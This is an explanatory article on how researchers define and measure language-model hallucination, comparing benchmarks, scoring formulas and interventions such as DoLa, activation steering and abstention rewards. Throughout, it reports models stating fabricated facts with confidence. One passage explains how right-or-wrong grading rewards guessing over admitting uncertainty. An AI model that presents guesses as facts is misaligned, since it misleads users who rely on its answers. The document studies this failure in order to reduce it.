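# Measuring whether a method reduces hallucination: factual accuracy, entity hallucination and reasoning consistency

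## What is a hallucination, and what would count as reducing it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Much of the output is correct, even though nothing in this procedure checks whether it is true. Researchers usually call output a hallucination when it is fluent, specific and false.

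In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for lead author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

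Many methods are meant to make models hallucinate less. Such a method is called an *intervention*, and the *baseline* is the same model answering the same questions without it. The usual evidence for an intervention is a better score on a benchmark, which is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The strength of that evidence depends on what the benchmark's builders counted as a hallucination, and the builders of different benchmarks disagree about that.

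### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

The term first became common in machine translation and summarization, where the model always works from a source text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) classed any span of a summary as hallucinated if the input document did not support it. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Some hallucinations misused material from the article (*intrinsic* hallucinations), and more added material that was not in it (*extrinsic* hallucinations).

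A hallucination can be true under this definition. One system dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but never mentioned in the article. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

Chatbots often answer without a source document, so the meaning of "hallucination" widened. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradict themselves. Avoiding one kind can produce the other. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage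 is faithful but false, while naming the current holder is true but unsupported by the passage.

A third option is to check output against the model's training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats errors about the world as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but it is consistent with the training data, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination. Most users would call it a mistake and not care about the distinction, but a developer might, since the remedy for outdated knowledge is new information.

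Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to cover all of this with one definition. Under it, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to a stated *reference world*, which may be a document, a database, a web page or the public record. A benchmark builder must also state what part of that world the model can see and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Liu and colleagues ask what is being measured when a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The answer matters because a model could become more faithful in summarizing and less accurate about the world, since the two tests use different references. The definition makes benchmark builders state which reference they chose, but it does not settle which one is right. Liu and colleagues also concede that open-ended questions have no complete reference,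 only a bounded one such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. Here, *factual accuracy* means how far a model's answers or claims agree with a trusted record of the world.

### Any error, or only a confident one

The other disagreement is about whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a hallucination as a *confident* error. They treat a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis the user can weigh. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, agree, reasoning that a confident falsehood gives the reader no cue to check it. Nearly all of the researchers they surveyed agreed that errors and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, though few had done so in their own work.

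Defining hallucination as confident error makes sense for users, because a doctor who says "probably" and is wrong misleads the patient less than one who sounds certain. But as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, a model could avoid hallucination, so defined, by hedging every answer, and the user would then not know which answers to doubt. They therefore want the hedge to match the model's own uncertainty about each answer, so that the model says "I am not sure" when it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again.

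Liu and colleagues object that confidence is only part of the problem. They describe a software agent that has to press a button on a web page, but whose internal picture of the page lacks the button. A well-calibrated agent reports that it is unsure how to go on, so it fails the task without asserting anything false.

The choice of definition can determine whether a method counts as reducing hallucination. An intervention that only adds "I may be wrong, but" before every false answer would eliminate hallucination under the strict definition and have no effect under the broad one.

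### The outcomes of a question

Older benchmarks often mark answers only as right or not right. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, a guess with even a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune a model to such tests therefore reward it for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty.

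*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a grade for answers that are nearly complete, and illustrates it with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place.

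| Outcome | When it applies | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains or matches the reference answer | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | Accurate, but not at the required level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference or differs in meaning | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The reply gives no answer | Not certain without checking a table |

*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A hedged wrong answer, such as "perhaps 28.0, but I am not sure", is hard to place in the table. Jackson and colleagues allow "not attempted" only when the model gives no answer, so this reply should count as incorrect. Kim and colleagues would class it as expressed uncertainty.

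An intervention that turns wrong answers into right ones reduces hallucination by any definition. Turning wrong answers into abstentions is less useful, because it spares the user some falsehoods but supplies no facts. An intervention may also turn right answers into abstentions or wrong answers, and a single average can hide both changes. The term "hallucination rate" is also ambiguous, because some benchmarks divide the number of errors by all questions and others by only some of them.

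A long answer, such as a biography, may contain thirty statements, some true and some false, so benchmark builders commonly split it into *atomic claims*, single statements that a grader can check one at a time.

### The main families of intervention

Huang's review covers 116 works on changing a model's behaviour without retraining it. It sorts the methods by what they act on: the evidence in the prompt, the scores of candidate tokens, the model's internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. Training can also serve some of these purposes, especially getting a model to abstain.

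**Retrieval** supplies evidence by searching a document collection or the web and adding what it finds to the prompt. This can help the model answer questions about things it never learned. But the retrieved passage may be outdated or wrong, and the model may misread an accurate one.

**Changing token choice.** These methods leave the prompt alone and alter the scores from which the model picks its next token. The best-known example is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers". A language model computes in a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the next token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, also read off the probabilities that an earlier layer would have produced. At each step they pick, from a set of candidate layers, the one whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's. They then score each token by

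log (final-layer probability) − log (earlier-layer probability)

after discarding any token that the final layer rates at less than a tenth of its favourite.

DoLa relies on the idea that words which merely sound right are already likely in the early layers, while factual knowledge tends to enter late. The paper's example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a likely answer in every layer, while "Olympia", the correct one, becomes more likely in the later layers. To illustrate with invented numbers, the final layer might give Seattle 0.45 and Olympia 0.40, where the earlier layer gave them 0.50 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding that takes the most likely token picks Seattle. DoLa scores Seattle at log(0.45/0.50) ≈ −0.1 and Olympia at log(0.40/0.05) ≈ 2.1, so it picks Olympia.

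Chuang and colleagues report gains of 12 to 17 percentage points for the LLaMA models of the time on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But whatever grows across layers is not necessarily true. As Huang notes, the growth can equally reflect increasing confidence in a mistake.

**Activation steering** changes a model's activations, its internal numerical states, while it generates text. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) worked on attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, using 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

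They then kept only the top-ranked heads and found a "truthful" direction for each, for instance the line from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. As the model writes each token, ITI shifts the output of each chosen head by α × σ along that direction, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it and α is a strength set by the user. With ITI, the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a LLaMA model with extra training to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Raising α further makes the model less helpful. Li and colleagues stress that "truth" has a narrow sense in this experiment, because the labels come from a benchmark about common human misconceptions.

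Some methods try to reduce hallucination by checking a draft answer for mistakes and then revising it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a single model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers those questions, and rewrites the draft to fix any inconsistencies. The model relies on the same learned knowledge for the draft and the checks, so a firmly learned error may survive. Other systems check the draft against retrieved documents instead.

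A prompt can tell the model to abstain unless it is confident, or training can reward it for abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) describes training with a reward that is positive for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a hallucination. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which adjusting the size of the reward for abstaining controlled the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

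### One answer with three errors

Edith Marlow is an astronomer invented for this example. A user asks a model who she was and whether she was already director of her observatory at the solar eclipse of May 1900. The model replies that Marlow was born in 1862, wrote a popular book called *The Patient Sky*, and became director in 1901. It concludes that she was therefore already director at the eclipse. According to the trusted record, she was born in 1864 and became director in 1901. She never wrote a book, and no book of that title exists.

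The birth year is an error of factual accuracy, because a grader can compare 1862 with the record and mark it wrong. The book is an *entity hallucination*, which means inventing a person, place, work, event or term in an answer, or describing one that does not exist. Benchmark builders can provoke this error by asking about something they made up. Bang and colleagues give the example of a question about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore they invented, and a reply that describes its unique collections. The last two statements about Marlow are a failure of *reasoning consistency*, which covers agreement among a model's steps, between its steps and its answer, and across equivalent versions of a question. Someone who had never heard of Marlow could spot this error, since nobody who took office in 1901 was already in office in 1900.

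The survey by Huang and colleagues gives a similar example of each: Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, an extinct "Parisian tiger", and a solution that goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3. The categories overlap, since the claim about a nonexistent book is also false, and so is the conclusion about the eclipse. The benchmarks differ in what they look for and what they check it against.

A method can fix one error in the answer and leave the others. Suppose retrieval finds a short encyclopedia entry with the right birth year, and the model changes 1862 to 1864. The entry mentions no books, so the model has no particular reason to drop *The Patient Sky*, and the muddle over the eclipse remains. An editor that removes nonexistent works would delete the book but leave the wrong birth year and the muddle. A similar problem arose in summarization. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization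 with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a system that replaced invented names in summaries with names from the source text. Sometimes the source held no correct replacement, and a wrong swap introduced a new error. The paper suggests that correct entities alone are not enough to make a summary faithful.

A consistency check could even introduce a new error into the Marlow answer. The model can remove the contradiction either by correcting its conclusion or by changing the date of her appointment to 1899. The second version reads well and would pass a test of reasoning consistency, but it replaces a correct date with a false one. Abstaining removes all three errors, but it also removes the correct date and doesn't tell the user who Marlow was.

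## What do factual accuracy benchmarks measure?

To catch the wrong birth year in the Marlow answer, a benchmark needs a question, a trusted record and a rule for comparing the model's reply with that record. Benchmarks differ widely in these choices. Some use questions about popular myths, others use questions about obscure details of law or software, and a few check each statement in a long answer. Although the scores are all percentages, they measure very different things.

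### Popular misconceptions

Much of the reputation of DoLa and ITI comes from their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. Some people would get these questions wrong because they believe a myth. One question is what happens if you wake a sleepwalker, and the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. The human writing used to train a model probably contains both the myth and the correction, and the benchmark tests which one the model repeats.

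Copper Sun's *AI hallucination is structural* (2026), a blog post about AI in marketing, gives the original results. The best model answered 58% of the questions correctly, people answered 94% correctly, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Copper Sun concludes that switching to a larger model will not fix factual errors. But these results are for models from 2021, and Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more accurate on difficult questions about specialist facts.

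TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version, in which the model writes a sentence or two and a judge decides whether the answer is true. The original judge was a copy of GPT-3 trained for the task. Because "I have no comment" counts as true, the benchmark also scores whether an answer is informative.

In the multiple-choice version, the tester supplies the candidate answers, so the model doesn't generate any text. The tester computes each answer's log probability by adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. There are two scores, MC1 and MC2. MC1 uses one true answer and several false ones, and the model earns the point if it gives the true answer the highest probability. MC2 allows several true answers and measures their share of the total probability.

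MC1 and MC2 can give different scores on the same question. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and two false answers 0.03 and 0.01. Its MC2 score is 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. If the MC1 version includes only the first true answer, the model scores zero because it gives one of the false answers a higher probability, 0.03.

Bang and colleagues point out that most papers use multiple choice, often MC1. The original judge has fallen out of use because OpenAI retired the model it was built on. Bang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with MC1 and then examined its free-form answers. In more than 200 of the cases that MC1 had marked wrong, about a quarter of the benchmark, they thought the model could have been factually correct.

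One of these questions assumes that visionaries in California got all their ideas from taking something, and asks what it was. A Llama model replied that the user was probably thinking of the stereotype about LSD, which is a reasonable answer. The reference answer is that the visionaries got their ideas from different sources. Bang and colleagues suggest that a false option can score highest under MC1 simply because its tone is closer to the model's usual style. If they are right, an intervention that changes a model's style could change its MC1 score without changing the content of its answers. They also dispute some of the reference answers and think the questions have leaked into training data.

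Their main objection is that TruthfulQA measures factuality, not hallucination. By their definition, a model that repeats a myth that appears often in its training data is not hallucinating, because its output is consistent with that data. They add that the answers to many of the questions change over time, so those questions also test knowledge of current facts.

A gain on TruthfulQA is evidence that a method makes a model less likely to repeat misconceptions, but only weak evidence that it reduces guessing. When chatbots made up titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, they were guessing at a fact they lacked, not repeating a popular belief. Better resistance to misconceptions would not obviously have helped.

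### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is closer to the dissertation case. Its questions are hard, and each has one short answer that the builders intended to stay the same over time. About 80% of the questions come from Wikipedia, according to Bang and colleagues. Google researchers later released SimpleQA Verified, 1,000 questions selected from the original after removing near-duplicates and correcting doubtful answers.

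SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These grades yield two main scores, the share of all questions the model gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and doesn't attempt the other 40, it scores 40% on the first and 67% on the second.

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the model answers, here 60%. *Selective error* is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong, here 20 out of 60, or 33%. *Joint error* is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, here 20%. Bang and colleagues call selective error the "hallucination rate" in their short-answer test.

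SimpleQA has become too easy for models that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. SimpleQA's builders estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty, so there is very little room to improve on that score. Adding search to a model that lacks it will probably produce a large gain on SimpleQA. But the gain shows that the model can look up facts that are easy to find, and users also ask about things that no web page answers neatly.

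#### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is harder, and it penalizes wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards the poor ones. For example, it first wrote a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases could fit, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on one particular page rather than on knowledge of Python.

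Jackson and colleagues also test the questions on leading models and use the results to keep the set difficult. A model that scores 40% has therefore correctly answered 40% of a set chosen to be hard for models like it, which does not mean that it is wrong most of the time in ordinary use.

During the test the model has no search tool and no documents. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted replies, the scores are:

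accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which the original paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

This rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time" and places it among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55% of the questions, so the model gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%).

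#### Why the rankings differ

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The new version drops questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000 according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Dropping them lowers most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise from 4.8 to 67.

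Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Fable 5.2 is not in the top three. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it is small enough to run on a phone.

Fable 5.2's own hallucination rate is about 57%, estimated from the published figures. If 79% of its replies are correct and its net score is 67, then about 12% are incorrect, which is about 57% of the 21% that are not correct. Because of rounding, the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

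Three hypothetical models show how the most accurate model can have such a high rate. Each answers 100 questions, and for simplicity, none gives a partially correct answer.

| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 12 | 8 | 68 | 12/20 = 60% | 12/92 = 13% |
| Cautious | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 2/50 = 4% | 2/52 = 4% |
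| Small | 5 | 8 | 87 | −3 | 8/95 = 8% | 8/13 = 62% |

The large model answers most questions correctly and usually guesses at the rest, while the small model can answer very few and usually abstains, so its hallucination rate is low. Selective error, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, is 62% for the small model and 13% for the large one. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer should look at this measure, on which the small model is by far the worst of the three. LFM3-1.7B may have a similar profile, since small models generally store fewer facts.

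The hallucination rate can go up when a model improves. Suppose the large model learns the answers to four of the questions on which it used to abstain. It still gives 12 wrong answers, but the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 20 to 16, so its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 75%. An intervention that supplies missing facts could therefore look harmful if a tester reported only the hallucination rate.

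The net score avoids that problem, but it depends on a judgement about how bad a wrong answer is. Jackson and colleagues add one point for a right answer and subtract one for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *q* of being right then scores *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score when *q* is above one half. That may suit a trivia app, but a hospital might consider a wrong answer four times as bad. A guess would then score *q* − 4(1 − *q*) on average, which is above zero only when *q* is above 80%. With that penalty, the large model scores 80 − 48 = 32 and the cautious model scores 50 − 8 = 42, so their order reverses.

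No single ranking shows which model is best, and Artificial Analysis doesn't rely on one. In its overall index of model ability, it weights accuracy at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. Testers can do better by publishing the four counts, because readers can then calculate whichever score fits their use.

Anyone can run such a test, because Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the original questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and the private questions. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, so the public questions seem to represent the rest well.

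### Long answers, checked claim by claim

Most people ask chatbots for explanations and summaries rather than answers to quiz questions, and a grader has to check such text claim by claim. In FActScore (Min et al., 2023), the model writes a biography, a second model breaks it into atomic claims, and a checker looks for each claim in Wikipedia. The score is *precision*, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

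Splitting text into claims takes some care. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a sentence says that the Japanese Empress's flag is square and has a chrysanthemum design on a white background. The splitter turns it into three claims, one each for the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape.

LongFact, from 2024, covers many topics besides biography and checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. Its checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), takes one claim at a time. A model writes a Google query, reads the snippets returned, and uses them to write another query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

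Precision alone doesn't show how much true information is lost when a model makes fewer claims. Suppose a baseline model writes a biography with 30 claims, of which 24 are true, so its precision is 80%. After an intervention, the same model writes a biography with 10 claims, of which 9 are true, so its precision is 90%. The reader now sees one false claim instead of six, but also learns only 9 true things instead of 24.

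LongFact's builders therefore added a measure of how much the answer contains. They choose a number *K* of true claims that a good answer ought to have, and define

recall@K = (number of true claims) / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With *K* = 32, the baseline biography has a recall of 75% (24/32) and the shorter one 28% (9/32). F1 falls from 77% to 43%, so the intervention looks like a failure. With *K* = 10, the baseline reaches the maximum recall of 100%, the shorter biography reaches 90%, and F1 rises from 89% to 90%. The same two texts can therefore produce a large loss or a small gain in F1, depending on how much the tester thinks a reader wants to know, so the tester should fix *K* before running the comparison.

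Real models show the same trade-off. Bang and colleagues ran their own long-answer test, with Wikipedia as the reference and *K* = 32. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than the larger Claude 3 Sonnet (65% against 57%) but lower recall (59% against 65%). Their F1 scores were both about 58.5%. Which of these older models hallucinated less depends on whether one counts only false claims or also missing true ones.

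### Conversations with citations

LongFact has become easy too. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 models even without web search, and attribute this to the web's thorough coverage of LongFact's topics. They also object to SAFE's reliance on snippets. If the evidence for a claim is in a table deep in a PDF, a snippet won't include it, and SAFE may reject a true claim.

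The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions about research papers come from well-known papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from obscure ones with 5 to 30. After each reply, another model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. The model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims.

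For law, research and medicine, a judge model extracts claims along with their citations. It runs up to five rounds of search, opens the full text where it can, and checks two things: whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. On whether the source supports the claim, the judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, and

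hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and checkable

Fan and colleagues illustrate the second check with a sentence that cites the right paper for SimpleQA but describes the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The reference passes because the paper exists, but the content fails because SimpleQA was designed to have answers that do not change.

In programming, citations are rare, so the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. A reply with even one invented function counts as a hallucination, and the score is the share of replies that do. The overall HalluHard figure is a plain average of the four subjects, so it mixes a share of claims with a share of replies. The separate subject scores are more informative.

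The results from early 2026 include a test of web search as an intervention, in which Fan and colleagues ran two of the models with and without it. Newer models have since replaced both. The figures are hallucination rates in per cent, measured per claim in the first three columns and per reply in the fourth.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
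| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases with search, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Both differences are small enough to be chance, since each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 replies, but there is no evidence that search helped in those two areas.

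Fan and colleagues count even a true statement as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source to it, because they want to know whether the claim is grounded in something the model can point to. A hallucination rate of 84% therefore does not mean that the model got nearly everything wrong. This test is stricter than one of factual accuracy, so its percentages are not directly comparable with LongFact's.

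Search also affected the results of the two checks differently. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims not supported by their sources fell from 84% to 30% for Claude, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think GPT-5.2 improved less because it cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from choosing sources that were easier to open.

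More reasoning did not always reduce hallucination. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with reasoning off, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. At higher effort the model made more claims and cited more sources, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

Hallucination can increase over the course of a conversation, which tests using single questions can't detect. In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, probably because the model's earlier replies are part of the prompt. In programming, rates fell over the conversation because users tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow it to fixing one function, which left less to invent.

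HalluHard only partly solves the problem of short answers. Fan and colleagues judge a random sample of five claims from each reply, and argue that this keeps models comparable when they write different amounts. But a random sample has the same expected precision as the whole text. In the biography example, the judge would find about 80% of the sampled claims true for the baseline and 90% for the shorter version. Sampling limits the number of claims to be judged and gives each reply similar weight, but the longer biography gets no credit for its 15 extra facts.

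### Invented names and faulty reasoning

A tester looking only at a factual accuracy score generally can't tell whether an intervention has eliminated invented names or doubled them. If someone asks who designed a certain bridge, a model can name the wrong engineer or an engineer who never existed, and SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience grade both replies as incorrect. In a long answer about Edith Marlow, a nonexistent book would be one false claim among perhaps thirty claims, with the same weight as her birth year. HalluHard is a partial exception, since it can identify nonexistent papers and software packages.

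Most of these questions are also about real things, so they give little indication of what a model does when a user asks about something that does not exist. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and research papers and others about ones the researchers had made up. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the real ones. The researchers suspect that a model has usually seen a few traces of an obscure paper, enough to prompt a guess, but none of an invented one.

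A grader who compares only the final answer with the record can also miss faulty reasoning. Suppose a model is asked whether Marlow was director of her observatory at the eclipse of May 1900. It reasons that she took over in 1911 and answers "no". She became director in 1901, so the grader marks the answer correct despite the wrong date. Fan and colleagues deliberately exclude reasoning errors from their definition of hallucination because they regard them as a different kind of failure that needs its own test.

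Checking every claim in a longer answer would catch the false date, but it can still miss a bad inference. For example, splitting the sentence "Marlow was born in 1864 and therefore became director in 1901" into claims produces one about her birth and one about her appointment, and drops the illogical "therefore". Both claims are true, so the sentence gets a precision of 100%.

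## What do entity hallucination benchmarks measure?

The model that answered the question about Edith Marlow credited her with *The Patient Sky*, a book that does not exist. A tester can look for this kind of error by asking the model about *The Patient Sky* and seeing whether it describes the book, or by asking about Marlow and checking the answer for people, works or places that do not exist.

When a benchmark question contains an invented name, the model only has to detect that the name is unfamiliar. When the question is about something real, the model has to avoid inventing a name in its answer. Many benchmarks put the invented name in the question because the replies are much easier to mark.

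### Questions about invented names

If a benchmark asks a model about something that does not exist, any answer that describes it as real is false, so the tester needs no answer key. The main difficulty is finding thousands of names that sound real but don't refer to anything.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented names by recombining parts of real ones. For technical terms, they replaced half the words of a real term with other real words or with blends. For example, they replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with "entermolecule", a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, conferences, creative works and places, they added a specific word or phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

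They then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, academic papers, books and code. They discarded any name that appeared even once, which removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates. After thinning out the entity names that shared a pattern, they had 62,411 names left, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

A name that is missing from Dolma could still be real, especially if someone coined it after 2023, when the collection ends. To check, Jung and Gonen had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look up 2,260 of the names with a search tool. It flagged 4.6% as real, and removing those changed the models' scores by about a third of a percentage point on average.

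The questions cover four things: whether the named thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. "Is 'X' a real term?" takes nothing for granted, while "Where was 'X' discovered?" presupposes that X exists. A judge model decides whether each reply abstains, and

hallucination rate = replies that do not abstain / all replies

Jung and Gonen define abstention broadly, counting any response that expresses uncertainty, points out the problem, requests more context, or suggests that the user meant something else.

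They tested 23 models, six of them on the full benchmark. The table gives those six models' hallucination rates in per cent.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
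| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |

On average, the six models hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Models often deny that a thing exists when asked directly, but describe it when the question assumes it exists. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name. The gap persists in newer models. On a subset of 1,060 terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 6% of the existence questions and 42% of the meaning questions. Testing models only on whether things exist will therefore underestimate how often they hallucinate in use, since users mostly ask about things they already believe exist.

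Llama 3.1 8B's 1.4% on dates looks odd next to its 10% on existence. This may be because Jung and Gonen count replies that decline to give a date as abstentions, even when those replies still treat the entity as real.

#### Reasoning, size and specialist training

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did worse than most other models. On the same 1,060 terms, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning effort hallucinated on only 4% of existence questions, but on 55% of meaning questions and 73% of place questions. Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, did even worse.

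At medium effort, GPT-OSS 20B's rate on place questions fell to 44%, but that rate covers only the 25% of replies that the model finished before reaching the length limit. The unfinished replies may well have been the difficult cases, so I would not read much into the drop as evidence that longer reasoning helps.

Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less either. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on place questions about entities fell from 33% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated on 51% of the questions about what a term means, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, but those two models differ in version as well as size.

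Jung and Gonen also compared general models with versions trained further in medicine or law, which is closer to testing an intervention. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47% of the time, against 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral 7B (76% against 67%), and on invented legal terms SaulLM 7B did much worse than the same Mistral model (90% against 64%). More exposure to a field's vocabulary evidently does not ensure that a model will notice a fake term.

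### Comparing invented names with real ones

A model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score on PhantomBench. Jung and Gonen therefore asked eight models the same kinds of questions about common real concepts, which each appear at least 500 times in Dolma. An ideal model would abstain on all of the invented names and none of the common concepts.

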